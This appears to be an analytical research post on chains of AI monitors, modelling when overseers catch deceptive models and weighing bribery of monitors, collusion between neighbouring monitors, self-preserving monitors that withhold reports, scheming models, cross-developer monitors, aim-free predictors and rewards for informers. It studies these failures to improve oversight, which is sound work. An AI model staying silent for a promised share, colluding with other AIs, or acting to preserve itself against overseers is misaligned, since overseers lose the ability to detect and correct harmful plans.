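Debate has the best rate, but a judge who picks at random is right half the time. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability but still usually lose, because the extra gain doesn't help much if they start far enough behind.

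These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, whose general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377. The widest gap they could test was 274 points, which is less than 400, so they made their estimates by extending the fitted lines and assuming that skill never levels off.

This assumption probably makes the estimate for Backdoor Code too pessimistic. More capable models did better at that game because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. Once a model's backdoors work every time, it can't improve in this way, but the fitted line keeps rising.

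None of the games tested reading the other side's chain of thought, either. A monitor that can read a plan to escape should have an easier job than a villager who hears only what the other players choose to say.

### When another link helps

For a chain to succeed, every step in it must succeed. In the simplest version of the model, one extra point of general ability is worth one extra point of skill to both sides. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then

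p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A) / 400))]ⁿ

where G is the general gap between the first overseer and the final target, and A is the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points ahead it would be against a model of equal general ability. The table uses a gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Each step, with a 400-point advantage | Whole chain | Each step, with no advantage | Whole chain |
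|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

Each extra link makes every step easier but adds another step that can fail. With the 400-point advantage, adding a second link helps but adding a third does not. No step can succeed more than 91% of the time, however small it is, so a very long chain will almost certainly fail somewhere. With no advantage, even tiny steps succeed only half the time, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in that case.

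A larger advantage makes longer chains worthwhile. If the gap and the advantage are both 800 points, one step still succeeds 50% of the time, but a chain of five steps succeeds 88% of the time and fails about once in eight attempts. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that US regulators require the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

The formula multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent, which they may not be. It also assumes the designer can choose the size of each step, but developers can't produce a model exactly 100 points better than the last one on demand. Ability sometimes jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in mathematics without written reasoning.

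Training experiments give some support to the idea of small steps, though in them the weaker model is more a teacher than a monitor, since it supplies the labels the stronger one learns from. On chess puzzles, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that the benefit of direct teaching flattened out as the gap in ability grew, while students taught through intermediate models kept improving. The paper still concludes that simple chaining won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried a chain from a weak teacher through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The intermediate model gave some protection against the teacher's errors, but too many still reached the final student.

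In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak teacher models train stronger student models to be harmless, and added a second goal that conflicted with the first. They then measured the share of the students' resulting errors that involved cases the teacher could not judge correctly but a model of the student's ability could. This share was usually at least a fifth, sometimes more than half, and it grew with the capability gap. Placing an intermediate model between teacher and student reduced it only somewhat.

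Yang and colleagues call this deception, which seems too strong a word for models as small as GPT-2. A teacher can't correct mistakes it doesn't recognize, so those mistakes may accumulate without any intent to deceive. A chain has the same weakness with or without intent, because the errors most likely to survive a step are the ones that step's overseer can't detect.

### Whether checking is easier than deceiving

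The advantage in the formula measures how much easier it is to check than to deceive. The usual objection to chains is that checking may not be easier. Clever people often can't tell whether someone less clever is lying, especially about private intentions, without the time and resources to gather evidence. If that is also true of AIs, an overseer would struggle to detect deception by a model of its own ability, let alone a more capable one, and each new link would make the chain less reliable.

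Some experiments suggest that deceivers have an advantage over detectors. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had a detector built on GPT-4 Turbo guess who the mafia were from transcripts of Mafia games. The detector did worse when the players were AIs than when they were people. All of this evidence comes from fairly old models, and Kao used only one detector.

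In Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, however, overseers gained more from each extra point of general ability than deceivers did. The results are compatible, because detection may start out behind and still catch up as models improve. In that case, a chain's upper links would work better than its lower ones. The fitted lines can't show whether this trend continues beyond the models tested.

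Theory also strongly favors the checker on some tasks. In computer science, a proof system lets a weak verifier confirm the result of a hard computation by questioning a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that an AI overseer has an extra advantage because it controls the model it is questioning. It can return the model to an earlier state and ask something else, and the model won't remember the first conversation, so it can't adjust its new answers to fit the earlier ones. But a chain needs this sort of advantage at every link, and a harmless plan for a customer database is much harder to define than a correct computation.

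A readable chain of thought should also help the checker, because a model that needs to write out its plan has to hide the plan as well as carry it out. If reasoning becomes harder to read in the stronger models higher up the chain of monitors, this advantage shrinks where it matters most.

Even when an overseer catches a problem, the level below has to understand the warning. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, staged negotiations over a used car whose failing transmission would cost about $6,000 to replace. The seller knew about the fault and had been told to hide it. A small monitor read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer of any concealment. Buyers walked away more often when they had the monitor, but the less capable buyers often couldn't turn a warning into a fair counteroffer and still accepted bad deals. A warning from the top of a chain passes through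 several levels before it reaches a person, and each level has to understand it. In the billing job, a monitor might correctly report that the new database will corrupt old invoices, and the next one down might describe this to the engineer as a formatting problem.

### Temptation in the upper links

The overseers in the games above were told to win and were offered nothing for losing, so the success rates don't account for the possibility of bribery. If the monitor added in a two-step chain had more than about a 13% chance of staying silent in return for a promised share of the gains, the chain's success rate would fall from the 58% in the table to below that of a single step.

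A company can't avoid this by using only monitors too weak to be tempted, because the monitor that reads the overseen model's reasoning has to be nearly as capable as that model. Suppose people can rely on monitors that score up to 130 (the threshold *b*). In the chain at the start of this section, only the monitor that scores 160 is above the threshold, and a dependable monitor reads its reasoning. If the overseen model scores 280 and the steps stay the same size, the monitors that score 160, 200 and 240 are all above the threshold. A dependable monitor reads the reasoning of the one that scores 160, but the monitors that read the other two could themselves be tempted.

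Those upper monitors might still report honestly if each expects the one below to catch it staying silent. In the earlier example of a promising plan and a fairly credible offer, reporting became the better choice once the chance of getting caught reached about 83%. If the table's figures also applied to catching a silent monitor, steps of 133 points would fall just short, at 82%, and steps of 100 points would be enough, at 85%. The temptation to stay silent can therefore be a reason to use more links than would be best based on skill alone.

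This deterrence fails if neighboring monitors collude. Small steps make collusion more likely in one respect, since models of similar ability will often come from the same developer and have similar training. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly worry that AIs policing one another might unite against people instead of against the AI that misbehaves.

Under Armstrong's restart rule, when a monitor reports the model above it, the whole chain starts again, which presumably means that the monitor is discarded too. A monitor that acts to preserve itself therefore has a reason not to report, even when nobody has offered it anything in return. A company could remove that reason by restarting only the levels above the monitor that made the report, but if the report was false, the company would be rebuilding the chain on top of the monitor that made the mistake.

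## Other ways to make a capable monitor trustworthy

Instead of adding links to a chain, a company can change the monitor itself. It could take the monitor from another developer, build one that has no aims, or reward it for honest reports. Each approach works on a different part of the earlier formula, in which silence pays when

(1 − d) × s × k × B − d × L > R

As before, d is the chance of getting caught, s is the chance that the plan succeeds, k is the chance that the promise is kept, B is the promised benefit, L is the loss if caught, and R is the value of reporting.

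### A monitor from another developer

A monitor trained differently from the overseen model is less likely to share its aims, so it would need a credible offer before it stayed silent. It should also make different mistakes, which would help it notice the overseen model's errors. Drexler recommends varied systems partly for these reasons, but most of the evidence is about differences in mistakes rather than aims.

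Two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, so simply counting agreements exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure named CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that, and a higher score means that they share mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each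 model gave to each option.)

The researchers then had nine models mark written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

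This bias can arise without favoritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Likewise, if the monitor in the billing job shares the overseen model's false belief about the database, it will miss the resulting error. The study shows only a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

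A weak overseer can also be more useful if it differs from the model it oversees. When the researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A weak monitor may contain information that the overseen model lacks, even if it contains less overall.

Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly mentioned a connection. Using a monitor from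 a different company therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

More accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so a larger overlap in their mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that they share a greater number. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the similarity scores come from answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from reading an agent's reasoning.

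### What a second monitor adds

A company could keep its own monitor and add one from another developer. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measures this with φ, the correlation between two monitors' right and wrong verdicts. It is 1 if they always fail on the same cases and 0 if their failures are independent. If each monitor misses a share m of the bad transcripts, the share that both miss is

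m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

The table uses two monitors that each miss 25% and shows how they would affect a third monitor facing the earlier temptation, with a promising plan, a fairly credible offer and a value of 1 for reporting. It assumes people discover the third monitor's silence whenever either of the others flags the case.

| φ | Both miss | At least one catches | Value of silence to the third monitor | Its better choice |
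|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% | −2.8 | Report |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% | 0.5 | Report |
| 0.8 | 21% | 79% | 2.4 | Stay silent |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 3.8 | Stay silent |

If the monitors fail independently, adding the second one catches about 19 more bad transcripts in every 100. At φ = 0.5 it catches about nine more, and at 0.8 about four. The company pays for a full second reading in each case. The deterrent also weakens, and in practice it would be weaker still, because a flag from another monitor shows that the third monitor missed something but not that it did so on purpose.

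Zanolini measured joint failures among twelve small monitors that checked payments. Each monitor used a model from one of four families and compared the payment with one of three company records. Monitors that read the same record tended to fail together. The correlation between sharing a record and failing together was 0.70, compared with 0.01 for sharing a model family.

These monitors didn't read any reasoning, so the result may not carry over to monitors that do. If it does, two monitors that read the same chain of thought may fail together more often than you'd expect, given that they come from different developers. Giving the second monitor different evidence, such as the actions without the chain of thought, might help more. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Claude Mythos 5's break-in when it read the transcript that way.

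Using a monitor from another developer also does little about B. That monitor may have its own aims, and the overseen model can offer it a deal too. Changing developers also wouldn't remove the general reluctance to give bad marks that the peer-preservation tests suggest.

### A monitor without aims

Zanolini got better results after adding a monitor that was an ordinary program rather than a language model. It compared the payment's details with the company's records, and no argument or offer could influence it. But such a program can't follow twenty pages of database theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that could follow the theory and would be just as hard to bribe.

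It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. To use it as a monitor, people choose a harm and a limit on its probability. The system estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause that harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below the limit. In the billing job, if the limit is 1% and the system estimates a 4% chance that a change will corrupt customer accounts, the change doesn't go through.

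According to Bengio and colleagues, a system needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world to be dangerous in the way an agent can be. Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals, and restricts the actions to producing probabilities. It also keeps no memory between questions.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains in more detail why a promise from the overseen model shouldn't work. It proposes converting most training text into records of who said what. The system would learn from "this author wrote that the drug works", and would have to estimate separately whether the drug works. If the chain of thought contained an offer, the system would treat it as something the overseen model wrote, which is evidence about what that model is planning and would probably raise the estimated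 risk.

Training would only bring the system's probabilities closer to those that a fixed set of data supports. It would never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by checking which had led to better outcomes in use, because that would favor versions that steer events.

The system doesn't prefer one outcome to another, so B is zero in the formula. Strictly speaking, the formula no longer applies, because the system isn't choosing between reporting and silence. Without such preferences, there would also be no upper limit *b* on how capable a dependable monitor can be. This would help, because Bengio and colleagues say the monitor must be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

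### Whether it could be both capable and free of aims

A model doesn't seem to need goals to predict what an agent will do. A word-count classifier, for example, can flag suspicious text and has none. But a network trained only to predict might still develop an internal goal-directed process, perhaps because such a process is good at working out hard answers. The network could then give accurate answers almost everywhere and distort the few that affect that process's goals.

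The 2026 paper answers with a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ starting share × amplification

The starting share is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy, before training. The amplification is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 30 answers, and a random predictor underestimates it half the time. About one predictor in a billion would underestimate it in all 30. If training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most about one in a million.

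The mathematics is sound if its conditions hold, but the result depends on two numbers that Bengio and colleagues argue are small and that are very hard to measure. My coin-flip figures are too favorable to the design because real errors aren't independent. A single false belief, such as that the internet in an exercise is simulated, could lower all 30 estimates together. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a monitor that can't be bribed could still fail to understand what it reads. The amplification could also be large if goal-directed processes help with prediction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a hidden process of this kind, but they argue that it would need a rare, coordinated pattern of errors.

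The version a company could build soonest also has the weakest assurance. In the short term, the 2025 plan would adapt an existing leading model, which has already learned to imitate people and pursue rewards. Bengio and colleagues make their stronger claims only about a system trained from scratch. Even for that system, the 2026 paper lists what converting the training text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

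The guardrail's risk limit also matters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a small simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among actions that could kill it, while a guardrail rejected those with an estimated risk above a limit. One type of guardrail prevented every death when the limit was low, but the agent died often when the limit was higher. Small risks add up over a long task. With a limit of 1%, an agent could take 100 actions that each carry a 0.9% risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 60%.

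*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If the trusted system has to match the agent's intelligence, and probably costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that companies will build agents anyway, which is why Bengio and colleagues included a monitor in their plan. Another is that a predictor only answers questions, so it can't do an agent's work by itself. People could get around this by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this would turn the whole system into an agent.

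So a simple predictor plausibly has no aims, but nobody has shown this for one that can match the best agents. The most capable current models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which this design rules out for the predictor. A developer would have to find out whether training on prediction alone can reach that level, and whether the predictor would develop aims in the process.

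### Rewards for informers

If a capable monitor may have aims, people can try to raise R by making reporting serve those aims better than silence does. Tirole's rule for human supervisors, that the reward must at least match the bribe that can reach them, indicates how large the monitor's reward would need to be.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks at how people have dealt with collusion in markets and suggests AI versions of the same measures. One of the most useful is leniency, under which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

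Offering leniency to colluders starts a race to confess, because each knows that another might confess first. In the billing job, the company could offer leniency to both models, so the monitor would have to consider that the overseen model might report their arrangement. This raises d as well as R. But the race ends once the overseen model escapes, since it no longer needs the company's leniency.

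A company could also pay a bounty for each confirmed report, or penalize monitors that it catches colluding, which would raise L. Penalties mean less to an AI than to a firm if the AI's record disappears when developers copy, modify or restart it. Idowu and colleagues also point out that an AI may collude without anything inside it that amounts to knowing that it is colluding. A monitor that approves bad work out of habit knows of no collusion to report, so neither leniency nor a bounty would change its behavior.

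### What people could offer

In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, set out what a deal with an AI might look like. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An early schemer has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. Because that successor may not share its aims, the early schemer has reason to consider a deal.

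The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI might spend it on computing time or a cause it favors, within limits that keep people safe. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging the work, reveal how it is dangerous, and disclose any signals that models use to collude when one monitors another.

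Redwood Research argues that people have an advantage over an AI's successors in negotiating with that AI, because people already exist and can negotiate openly. This advantage is smaller in chain-of-thought monitoring, because the overseen model also exists already and the monitor reads its text every day. But people can talk with the monitor at length and pay it now, while the overseen model can only write text that the monitor may or may not act on.

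The size of the overseen model's promise is still a problem. In the earlier example, the promise was worth 1,000,000 and had a 1% chance of paying out, so a monitor that wants as much as possible would need a guaranteed payment of about 10,000 to prefer reporting.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Suppose the monitor values a payment at its square root. The promise, a 1% chance of 1,000,000, is then worth 1% of 1,000, or 10, and a sure payment of 100 would match it. If the monitor thinks people will pay only half the time, they would have to offer 400, compared with 20,000 for a monitor that values every unit equally. People could therefore afford to reward honest reports even when the monitor has been promised an enormous amount.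 But this would help only if the training worked, and a developer who is worried about the monitor's aims has already had trouble shaping them.

### Whether the monitor could believe them

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle. People can offer the AI more to make up for its doubts, but an offer that is too large is hard to believe. An AI also can't own property or sue anyone. The foundation is meant to address this, but for it to work, the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company that trained it.

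A more basic problem is that developers control almost everything an AI sees. They routinely test models in invented situations and can train false beliefs into them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that a capable AI might still recognize a real offer if it knew enough about AI research to judge how hard the evidence would be to fake. But its author thinks current models have no source of information secure against such deception. The essay favors quick, irreversible payments over promises about the distant future.

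Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes another proposal, in which developers would attach a special tag to genuine offers, never use it when lying, and compensate models they had deceived for a safety test. One way to raise d is to stage fake bribes from the overseen model, but each one also gives the monitor a reason to doubt later offers from people. With a reliable tag, a company could keep using fake bribes while making its own offers believable.

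There is little evidence that payment works. In an experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the offer of money had no more effect than the chance to raise an objection with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. Having a way to object may have been enough. Claude was also objecting on its own behalf, which is quite different from reporting another model's misbehavior.

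### Reports made for the reward

A bounty gives the monitor a reason to accuse models that did nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers accept a false report with probability f, and the company pays W for each report they accept and takes away P for each one they reject. Inventing a report pays unless

P ≥ W × f / (1 − f)

If reviewers accept one false report in ten, a penalty of about 11% of the reward is enough to cancel the expected gain from making one. If they accept half, the penalty has to equal the reward, and if they accept 80%, it has to be four times as large. The more capable the monitor is relative to its reviewers, the more convincing its false reports will be. A large penalty would also discourage an honest monitor from reporting cases it isn't sure about.

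The company can limit this by rewarding only reports that people can check, such as a quotation from the chain of thought that states a harmful plan. Checking a quotation takes a minute, and the monitor can't forge one if the company keeps its own copy of the transcript. But the reward then covers the plainest cases, where a weaker monitor might have done just as well. For a report that depends on twenty pages of database theory, reviewers would have to trust the monitor or wait for better tools.

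Rewards can also encourage the misbehavior they are meant to expose. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. Transformer gives the example of an AI that learns it can earn $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming, and decides to scheme and save the evidence. One comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. Paying for an admission alone seems unwise, since a model that hadn't schemed could also confess. Redwood Research would probably pay only AIs that were scheming and could help.

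Another drawback of rewarding a monitor for honest reports is that it works only if the monitor wants something, which the overseen model can also offer. If a company trains its monitor to value computing time so that it can reward honest reports, the overseen model then knows to promise computing time too. A monitor without aims would avoid this problem.
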